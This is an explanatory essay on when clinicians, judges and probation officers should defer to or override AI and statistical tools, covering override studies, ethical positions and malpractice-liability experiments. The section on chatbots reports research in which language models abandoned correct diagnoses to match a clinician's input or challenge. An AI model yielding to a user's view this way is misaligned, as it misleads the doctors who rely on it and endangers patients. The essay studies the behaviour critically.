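Error rates describe a tool's performance over many cases, and a professional may know something about the current case that changes how likely the tool is to be right. The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An equation puts the probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then the professor's doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nothing is wrong with the equation, but it had no way to account for the broken leg, so nobody sensible would still rely on its estimate.

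A radiologist has a "broken leg" of this kind if she knows that a surgeon operated last month at exactly the spot the software marked. The fact is reliable, it bears directly on the result, and the software didn't have it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives both unusual facts and errors in the data as grounds for letting a human override an algorithm. A factor the software has already counted is a much worse reason to override it, because the professional would be counting that factor twice.

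She may also have grounds to discount the AI if the case is unlike those its makers trained and tested it on. Performance can change a lot even between ordinary variants of a scan. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, one tool's sensitivity was 77.8% on scans taken in the late arterial phase, soon after contrast dye is injected, and 56.2% on those taken later, in the venous phase. The tool also failed to analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans, so the absence of a flag didn't always mean that it had assessed the scan and found no embolism.

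A professional may also accept the AI's estimate of the risk but weigh the possible harms differently. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a sentencing tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but they systematically departed from it. The judges may have agreed that young offenders were more likely to reoffend but thought this a poor reason to imprison them for longer. But a different weighing of harms can also disguise prejudice. In Kentucky, judges ignored a tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

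### Clinical and statistical prediction

Meehl made the best-known argument for overriding a formula, but he is more famous for concluding that people should usually trust it. His book reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a fixed statistical rule. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, says his early conclusion strongly favoured the statistical method. By his 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, there were 136 studies from many fields, and the formula did as well as the clinician or better in at least 95% of them.

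This suggests that people treat too many cases as exceptions, though it doesn't refute the broken-leg argument. Nearly every case has something unusual about it, but few unusual facts settle the outcome as decisively as a broken leg settles whether someone will go to the cinema. A professional who departs from the formula whenever a case seems special will therefore depart too often.

This record is limited evidence about current AI. Many of the formulas predicted behaviour or outcomes from a short list of facts, which is a different task from reading a scan. A statistical tool can also outperform people and still perform poorly. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 11 common tools and rated their performance as poor to moderate. Most of these comparisons also test a professional working alone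 against a formula working alone. A professional who sees the formula's answer and overrides it only occasionally might do better than either.

### Judges and probation officers who override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested that possibility using 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain each defendant. By law, they were to consider only whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. They overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

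Such overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so Angelova and colleagues could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates differences in values from differences in skill. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking of who is riskiest, and only wants to release more people, performs the same as the algorithm. She does better or worse only if her own ranking is better or worse.

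Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Among the 90%, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that a *different* defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. So real broken legs do exist in bail cases, but most judges were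 bad at recognising them. The evidence about what the good judges did differently is only suggestive, since 10% of 62 judges is about six people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, also notes the small sample.

Probation officers seem to do no better. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under US federal supervision after a conviction. A scoring tool put each person in one of four risk levels, and officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards. About half of the changes followed official policies, mostly a policy for people convicted of sex offences, and the rest were discretionary.

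The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than one who wasn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5. Among all the people whose risk level officers changed, the AUC fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.56 with the new ones. For discretionary changes alone, it fell from 0.67 to 0.63, so the policies caused more of the drop than officers' own judgement did. The officers' most common reason for a discretionary change was substance abuse, which the tool already counted.

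Closer supervision may have prevented some of the crimes, which would make a correct override look like a mistake, so the true loss of accuracy could be smaller than it appears. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. But both sets describe the same people, so the rates had to match, and the match doesn't rule out an effect of supervision.

Most other studies of offenders had similar results. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, cite one with 38,689 offenders. The AUC was 0.740 for the tool's score and 0.456 for the overrides, which is worse than guessing. They also cite a study in which overrides improved prediction, but it included only 19 overrides.

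Angelova and colleagues mention similar evidence from other professions. Hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm ended up with worse employees, and most departures by doctors from atrial fibrillation guidelines had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

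### Overrides in pulmonary embolism

Radiologists might override AI more wisely than judges, because they can look at the evidence again instead of predicting someone's future behaviour. The largest study of their overrides in ordinary practice, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), covers 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at eight sites of one US hospital system. Between 2019 and 2022, the system introduced an AI tool that showed an orange alert when it detected a clot, almost always after the radiologist had opened the scan.

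Radiologists rejected a positive AI result on 1.7% of scans and diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't detected on 1.6%, so the two kinds of override were about equally common. They agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones, but this gap doesn't necessarily show a special distrust of positive results, because the AI flagged only about one scan in nine.

In the first year, they rejected about 30% of flags. By the second year this had dropped to 12%, and then it levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have slipped into automation bias. The researchers also suggest that fear of liability for missed clots may have contributed. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because it had no independent check on who was right.

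Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Women rejected 11.6% and men 18.0%, while years of experience made no clear difference. Radiologists who hovered the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the AI most often, at 91%. Agreement was about 81% both among those who rarely looked at the alerts and among those who looked at nearly half. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked were ignoring the AI and those who looked at nearly half were checking it critically, which would mean that the same override rate can come from opposite habits.

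The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed at around 3.6 hours. Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, though the researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged. Because the before-and-after comparison spans the Covid pandemic, it can't show whether the AI contributed to the rise.

To see how disagreements turned out, they looked at the 1,375 patients who had another scan within 30 days:

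| First scan | Same disagreement again | Both found a clot | Both found no clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found a clot, AI did not | 31.2% | 14.6% | 54.2% |
| AI found a clot, radiologist did not | 0% | 30.8% | 65.4% |

The researchers conclude that overrides of negative AI results were more persistent than overrides of positive ones, because the radiologist and the AI often repeated the same disagreement at follow-up. But a disagreement can persist without the radiologist being right. The ranking reverses when overrides are compared by how often the radiologist's original answer survived. Radiologists found a clot again in 46% of second scans after overriding a negative result, and again found no clot in at least 65% after overriding a positive one.

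Neither measure shows who was right about the first scan, because treatment can dissolve a clot and new clots can form within a month. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both detected a clot on the first scan, both detected one again in only 36% of follow-up scans. The groups are also small. The percentages imply about 48 patients in the first row and 26 in the second.

A more useful comparison is with patients whom both the radiologist and the AI had originally cleared. Both found no clot on 87% of those patients' follow-up scans, so at most 13% had a clot that both could see. Among patients whose AI flags the radiologist had rejected, 31% had such a clot. Some of the rejected flags probably marked real clots, although doctors chose whom to scan again, and those patients may not have been typical.

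### A chatbot that already knows the professional's opinion

The embolism tool analyzed the images without being given the radiologist's opinion. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion often types in her working diagnosis, which makes the chatbot's answer much less useful as independent evidence.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first saw the case alone, then with an expert clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs before the model saw the clinician's list and 93.5% after. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

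When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than alone. Some of that gain was presumably copying. When the researchers substituted a misleading list that omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro had no drop. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the effect sizes are probably out of date, but a doctor using a new model has no obvious way to tell how much a clinician's list would sway its answer.

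In the worked example, an independent "no" from the AI would cut the probability of disease from 1.8% to 0.2%. A chatbot that copies the doctor's "no" leaves it at 1.8%, and the doctor may feel reassured for no reason. Copying also removes disagreements that would have prompted another test. If the chatbot copied her half the time at random, it would miss half of the mistakes it could otherwise have flagged.

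Challenging a chatbot's diagnosis doesn't help much either. Lopez and colleagues challenged models' diagnoses, sometimes with the correct answer and sometimes with a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o dropped a wrong diagnosis every time, but it also dropped a correct one 97% of the time, so a doctor who gets it to change its answer has learned almost nothing about which of them was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering changed their answers much less often. They accepted a correction in only 26% to 28% of cases and dropped a correct diagnosis in 6% to 7%.

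For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own list of diagnoses before telling it anything about the clinician's reasoning. If the clinician has to share her view, it helps to add that she isn't confident in it. In the three models they tested, this largely or wholly recovered the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input, and it kept the benefit of good input. The clinician can still read the case and reach her own conclusion before asking the model, as long as she writes that conclusion where the model can't see it. She would also have to check the notes she pastes in, since they may contain her working diagnosis.

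## Defer, overrule or ask a colleague: the positions and their problems

A doctor can work out that a flagged patient has a one-in-seven chance of disease and still not know whose view should decide what happens next. Pozzi and colleagues group the existing answers into three positions: the clinician should defer to the AI, should be able to overrule it, or should bring in a second clinician. They use an invented case to show problems with all three.

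### Dr Parker and PE-TER

A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism in a minor lung artery. Up to 30% of people with an untreated embolism die. The standard treatment is blood thinners, which can cause major bleeding. But clots this small may not always need treatment, especially in someone prone to bleeding, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

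Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, wants to monitor the patient closely without giving any drugs. PE-TER, a hypothetical treatment recommender, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The hospital has used PE-TER for over five years, and its recommendations are about as good as those of human clinicians. The patient seems stable and, after bad experiences, is worried about taking blood thinners.

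Dr Parker and PE-TER both find a clot but differ on what to do, so a more accurate reading of the scan wouldn't help.

### Deferring to the AI

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue for deference by comparing AI with ordinary expertise. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI system surpasses the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should likewise align her verdict with its output.

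Bjerring and Busch's argument is explicitly about AI systems that really are better than doctors. They admit that many published results are hard to reproduce, and they set such problems aside by assumption. Pozzi and colleagues object that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. They may be right, but that wouldn't refute the argument. It would mean that the obligation to defer hasn't arisen yet.

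Pozzi and colleagues also count Grote and Berens (2020) as defenders of deference. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and a skin-cancer classifier that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Because the software has probably learned from many experts' judgements, they think that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice". But they have novices particularly in mind, and they warn that a doctor who can't assess how the software reached its answer lacks proper grounds for deferring to it. Bjerring and Busch spend most of their paper on how deference would affect patient-centred care, and they suggest that this effect might be a reason to give up the obligation to defer.

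The better objection is the broken-leg argument from the previous section. PE-TER compares the patient's data with the outcomes of similar patients, while Dr Parker can see how the patient is coping and hear what worries them. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, describes real teams of hospital specialists who overruled recommendations that followed the guidelines, because of other illnesses, earlier side effects or patients' preferences that were missing from the AI's input.

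The PE-TER case is a slightly awkward illustration, though. In Pozzi and colleagues' example, the system compares the patient with people who are stable and "overall healthy", but this patient has kidney disease and previous bleeding. If PE-TER made that comparison, Dr Parker could reject its recommendation as a plain error.

Some evidence suggests that doctors should defer to narrow AI tools more often than they do. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images and could revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of those cases and were then right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 33 times (31.7%). Even professors of otology were right in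 just 11 of their 26 rejections. Always deferring would have lost the 33 correct diagnoses and corrected at most 71 errors, since the AI may also have been wrong in some of those 71 cases.

### Keeping the final say with the clinician

Official guidance mostly takes the opposite approach, and Pozzi and colleagues collect several examples. The American Medical Association recommends that, with few exceptions, medical decisions involve a human who can override the model. The World Health Organization wants clinicians to be able to override AI decisions. Under the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of AI principles, a human should make the final decision, where time permits, if it affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation. The EU's AI Act requires that humans be able to override high-risk systems.

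Much of the academic literature takes a similar view. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles and found a strong emphasis on human physicians being irreplaceable, partly because clinical reasoning depends on context and experience. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study, several patients and cardiologists thought that professionals should always check the AI's results and overrule them when necessary.

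It is hard to know when this is necessary. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the guidance leaves the decision to the individual user, who may dislike algorithms and override a reliable one. Their example of the danger is a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, a theme park in England, where five people were seriously injured on the Smiler rollercoaster after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that there is little documentation of comparable incidents with medical AI.

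They also object that overruling is all or nothing, whereas PE-TER's recommendation might lead Dr Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, a compromise that neither had proposed. But nothing in the guidance they quote prevents this, since a doctor with the final say can choose the short course. The guidance specifies who makes the decision and leaves open how much the AI's result should influence it. Pozzi and colleagues concede in a footnote that some accounts of human control are compatible with their view.

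A right to override can also be hard to use in practice. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, justifying the lack of a biopsy and reassuring the patient. When agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, a doctor who is only mildly confident will probably agree.

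### Asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give a second opinion if the AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, but not if the two agree.

Kempt and Nagel start from what makes a human second opinion useful. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they see that they need more evidence. A physician can't do this with a diagnostic system, which responds to data and not to arguments. She could adjust its settings until the output looked sensible to her, but then it would only confirm what she already thought. Software that highlights the features behind a result helps a little, but Kempt and Nagel argue that the physician still has to interpret those features using her own assumptions, so she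 isn't receiving the system's reasons as she would a colleague's.

A physician who disagrees with an AI's result can't responsibly ignore it, and she can't change it by arguing, so the burden of proof falls on her. Consulting a second physician gives her someone to reason with and keeps responsibility with people.

In Kempt and Nagel's analogy, a physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague sends back a conflicting diagnosis and dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think we wouldn't allow the physician to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems too strong. A doctor who reads an old biopsy report doesn't usually check whether the pathologist is still alive. The colleague's death makes it impossible to ask questions, which is a good reason to consult someone else,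 but it doesn't make the diagnosis less likely to be correct.

The rule has practical drawbacks, some of which Kempt and Nagel accept. It saves less time than letting the AI go first, and it works only if there are other physicians to ask. Where there are none, Kempt and Nagel think the need for care outweighs their concerns about responsibility. Pozzi and colleagues add that an embolism may need treatment before a second opinion is available, and that the second physician might recommend a third treatment, leaving Dr Parker with more disagreement than before.

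How much work the rule creates depends on the tool. In the studies from the previous section, it would have sent about 3% of suspected embolism scans to another reader, which is manageable, but nearly a third of chest X-rays.

A second physician, even if available, may not resolve the disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* compared AI models with anaesthetists on a scale of how ill patients are before an operation. The disagreements were concentrated in cases where the anaesthetists also disagreed with each other. In such cases, the second opinion depends partly on who is on duty. The rule works better for the head CT, where a neuroradiologist may see at once that the marked spot is a calcification.

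Cardiologists in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said they would order further investigations if an AI contradicted them about whether a patient had coronary artery disease. Many also mentioned consulting a colleague.

### Authority or evidence

Pozzi and colleagues reject four assumptions that they argue all three positions share: that clinicians should always resolve a disagreement with an AI, that they should do so by deciding which of the two has epistemic authority, that agreement is unproblematic, and that disagreement makes the clinician and the AI opponents.

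They take their definition of epistemic authority from the philosopher Arnon Keren. On his account, when someone with authority on a question answers it, she gives other people a reason to believe the answer and a reason to disregard their other evidence. For example, an airline passenger who takes the pilot's word that the plane is safe doesn't weigh it against her own assessment of the wings.

An AI doesn't gain this kind of authority just by being more accurate. In the earlier worked example, the doctor was less accurate than the AI, but her reading still contained information that the AI's result didn't. If the AI's result already reflected everything she knew, her opinion would add nothing and she should defer.

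Bjerring and Busch assume something close to this, since the future systems they describe have more information than even expert practitioners. They cite an eye-scan study in which the gap between the software and the clinicians narrowed considerably once the clinicians could see patients' histories and notes, as they normally would. So whether a doctor should defer depends largely on what information the AI had, and PE-TER had no access to the patient's worries.

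Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between *peers*, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that this idea applies to AI, because the usual tests for a peer, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, are hard to apply to software. Even if an AI were a peer, on the equal-weight view the doctor should give its opinion the same weight as her own rather than defer to it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to do this, which is to add the two sets of probabilities and rescale them. If a dermatologist thinks a mole is 80% likely to be cancer and the software's figure is 20%, the result is 50%, which is a good reason to do a biopsy but not to adopt the software's diagnosis.

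Adam Elga's version of the equal-weight view is more useful here, because it also covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself. Elga asks how likely you would have thought you were to be right, before working through the case, if you had known that you and the adviser would disagree. A radiologist could estimate this from records of who was right when she and the tool disagreed. Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts, so someone who has read it correctly shouldn't give up her view just because another reader disagrees. Elga's approach suits a radiologist who has only the two conflicting readings, and Kelly's point matters more when she can identify what misled the tool.

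### Whether agreement needs the same scrutiny

Kempt and Nagel place the burden of proof on the physician only when she and the AI disagree. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs just as much justification. A physician and an AI can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, so a physician who doesn't know the AI's reasons can't tell whether its result supports hers. She also can't question the AI when it agrees with her, so consistency would require another physician in every case. The AI would then slow diagnosis, which Jongsma and Sand consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

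When a clinician and an AI are both wrong, their agreement can make the clinician surer of her mistake. Pozzi and colleagues cite work on this danger, called "false confirmation". In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues watched clinicians plan treatment with AI information and found that results matching an existing plan could make them more confident in it.

Still, agreements may need less scrutiny than disagreements. With the figures from the worked example, and assuming independent errors, a patient cleared by both the doctor and the AI has about a 0.2% chance of disease, compared with 14.3% for one cleared only by the doctor. A hospital that can't give every case a second reading should clearly use most of its second readings on disagreements. But if the AI misses half of the patients the doctor misses, half of her misses are in the agreed cases, which no one would re-read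 under Kempt and Nagel's rule. Having another physician re-read a random sample of agreed cases would show how common such errors are, with far less work than re-reading them all.

Jongsma and Sand also infer too quickly that, because agreement with the AI needs a reason, it needs another physician. A radiologist who read the scan before seeing the AI's result already has reasons for calling it normal, and they don't depend on the AI. She can justify her conclusion without explaining why the software reached the same one. Their argument is much stronger when the radiologist saw the AI's answer first and found it plausible.

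### Leaving a disagreement open

Pozzi and colleagues themselves propose asking where the disagreement comes from before deciding what to do about it. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, since only she has spoken to the patient. They may weigh the same evidence, such as the earlier bleeding, differently. Or they may rank the possible harms differently. Both recommendations are cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against a bleed.

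The clinician then has many more options than accepting or rejecting the AI's result. She can reconsider or adjust her view, look for more evidence, repeat a test, postpone treatment, change the dose, switch to a different treatment or refer the patient to another specialist. Pozzi and colleagues think a disagreement can be valuable because it reveals uncertainty the clinician would otherwise have overlooked, and the anaesthesia results support this view. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that there should be no standard protocol for all disagreements.

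This describes good clinical practice better than the three positions do, but it helps less with the decision. Dr Parker still has to decide whether to treat the patient, even if she hasn't settled who is right. If she postpones the drugs while she thinks, the patient is monitored closely but not treated, which is what Dr Parker wanted in the first place.

Compromise isn't automatically safer either. A short course of blood thinners still exposes the patient to some of the bleeding risk Dr Parker was trying to avoid, and needs to be a good treatment in its own right. The sepsis experiment described earlier gives some support for compromise, but only on treatment plans.

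Pozzi and colleagues also criticise the official guidance for leaving clinicians to decide when overruling is necessary, but their own proposal leaves at least as much to the clinician's discretion. A hospital could accept their point that disagreements vary and still adopt simple rules for common ones, such as a quick second reading whenever a head-scan tool flags a bleed that the radiologist can't see.

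When the disagreement is about values, the patient should have a large say. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients can't reasonably be asked to choose between rival authorities they aren't equipped to assess, and that the clinician must remain responsible for acting in their interests. That is convincing if the question is what a scan shows, but a patient who has had a serious bleed knows better than Dr Parker or PE-TER how much they fear another one. If Dr Parker explains both risks and how uncertain they are, the patient's answer may settle the matter without anyone deciding whether the doctor's judgement or PE-TER's was better.

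### Answering for a conclusion one can't explain

Bjerring and Busch worry mainly that a doctor who defers would have to act on conclusions she can't explain. They imagine a patient called Mary. A highly accurate neural network puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%, based on hundreds of variables whose connection with the disease nobody understands. Mary asks why *her* risk is so high, and the doctor can only tell her that the system is very reliable. In a second version, the network ranks removing both breasts far above the hormonal treatment Mary would prefer, and the doctor can't explain the ranking.

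The philosopher Alex John London replies that medicine has always been like this, since doctors prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. Bjerring and Busch respond that for most technologies, some expert can explain how they work. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can say who took part in the trials, how researchers tested it and how large the effect was.

But a doctor could say much the same about a well-tested AI system. She could tell Mary how many women the researchers tested it on, whether those women were like Mary, and how many of those with a score of 92% went on to develop cancer. A drug trial doesn't explain why a particular patient will respond, either. So the doctor can answer for her decision to rely on the system, even though she can't explain its conclusion. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma describe epistemic humility as recognising the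 limits of one's knowledge and being willing to share them. Telling Mary "I don't know why the system ranks this treatment first, but here is its record" would be humble in this sense.

Kempt and Nagel would say that a good record isn't enough. The record shows that the system is usually right, but when the system conflicts with the physician's diagnosis, relying on its record decides the dispute in its favour without resolving it. They are right that deciding a dispute differs from resolving it, but how much that matters depends on the medical decision. A good record is enough reason to order another scan. Before Mary agrees to a double mastectomy, she needs to know how women like her fared with each treatment. If nobody can tell her that, her doctor has good reason not to adopt the system's ranking as her own advice.

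## Liability and workplace pressure to follow the AI

Suppose the radiologist with the flagged head CT has looked again and still thinks the marked spot is a calcification. On medical grounds alone, she would report the scan as normal, but she may also be thinking about what will happen to her if she is wrong. *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI as a source of stress, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings in their image archives. If the patient turns out to have a bleed, a lawyer could show a jury the image with the software's mark on it.

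Her other mistakes carry much less personal risk. If she orders a needless repeat scan, the patient loses some time and the hospital some money, but a lawsuit is unlikely. If she overrides the flag and is right, probably nobody notices. In the earlier worked example, another test was worthwhile only if a miss was more than six times as bad as a needless test. A doctor who is mainly protecting herself would order the test even if the ratio were much lower, because needless tests do her little harm.

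This is different from automation bias. Her opinion of the scan hasn't changed, but she acts as if it had.

One hospital's rules contain a similar imbalance. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a hospital branch in Shenzhen where a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the clinician and the AI were both wrong, managers, the developer and independent experts review the case and divide the liability. Clinicians are also liable if they skip the mandatory checks, but one who has done them and is still unsure has an obvious reason to agree with the AI.

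### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested whether jurors would treat radiologists this way, in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. In one version, read by 652 people, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, read by 682, the radiologist had missed a cancer. Participants read one of five accounts of what the AI had found, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

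| What participants learned about the AI | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

For the missed bleed, 56.3% of jurors found against the radiologist when there was no AI, 72.9% when the AI had caught the bleed, and 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. Most of the gap between the two AI results is a penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI, since the rise from 56.3% to 72.9% was significant. The drop from 56.3% to 50.0% could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear that missing the bleed along with the AI helped the radiologist.

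Knowing the AI's error rate made a large difference in the bleed case. Once participants knew that half of the AI's positive results were false, they were no harsher on the radiologist than if there had been no AI. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the figure by less than six points. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that this is because people tend to think AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic when they learn that it doesn't.

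Even the 50% figure makes an override look less reasonable than it may have been, because it covers all of the AI's flags, including those on bleeds that any radiologist would see. In the worked example, half of all the AI's flags were likewise false, but six in seven of the flags that the doctor disagreed with were false.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same group then tested whether it matters how the radiologist reached the wrong answer. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026) describes an experiment with 282 participants, again about a missed brain bleed. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms, and the AI correctly flags the CT. The radiologist sees no bleeding, so the patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone who is bleeding,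 and suffers irreversible brain damage.

When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment with no AI, so reading the scan twice may have removed most of the penalty, though comparisons between separate experiments are rough.

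Jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had missed the bleed twice, which is slightly odd. They may have given credit for the extra effort, or taken an opinion formed before the flag as a sign that the radiologist hadn't been careless. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the second version added both an extra reading and an independent first opinion. The difference matters to a hospital because double reading takes more of the radiologist's time.

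Baird describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the radiologist's caution then causes patients anxiety and unnecessary follow-up.

In both experiments, the radiologist rejected a correct flag. A radiologist can also override a negative result, for example by reporting a bleed that the software didn't detect. If there was no bleed, a stroke patient might not get t-PA and be left disabled. Neither experiment tested how jurors would judge that mistake, so they are evidence of pressure to act on the AI's flags, but not of pressure to accept its negative results.

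### When following the AI causes the harm

Some legal scholars expected the opposite pressure. Malpractice law generally protects doctors who give standard care, so a doctor who followed an AI's unusual recommendation would seem to be taking a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), analyzing responses from 1,356 US adults. In their scenario, an AI tool recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug for ovarian cancer or five times that dose. The physician accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

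Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. It is easiest to see what the AI contributed by sorting both sets of ratings by the dose that the patient received:

| Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (2020) | 5.77 | 4.55 |
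| Nonstandard (2020) | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Standard (2023) | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard (2023) | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. So participants rated physicians lower for following advice to give unusual treatment than for following advice to give standard treatment, but they marked physicians down more for rejecting the AI's advice. A physician who followed wrong advice to give the very high dose scored slightly better than one who rejected correct advice to do so and gave the standard dose.

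Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a successful replication. The pattern held, but the AI's support now added only 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier value, and the standard dose added 0.29. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the size of the 2020 effect as a stable fact about juries.

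The researchers also tested whether the incentive depends on having lay jurors. German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, so the researchers gave the scenario to 248 physicians at German university hospitals. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting standard advice as less reasonable (5.31) than accepting it (6.03). They rated accepting nonstandard advice about as highly as accepting standard advice. Among 1,358 German laypeople, the AI's support made almost no difference when the physician gave the nonstandard dose.

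Professionals who follow the AI and are wrong are therefore less likely to be found liable than those who override it and are wrong, but their risk is still substantial. In the Bernstein experiment, half of the participants found against a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed, and nearly two-thirds did so in the cancer case.

### From vignettes to verdicts

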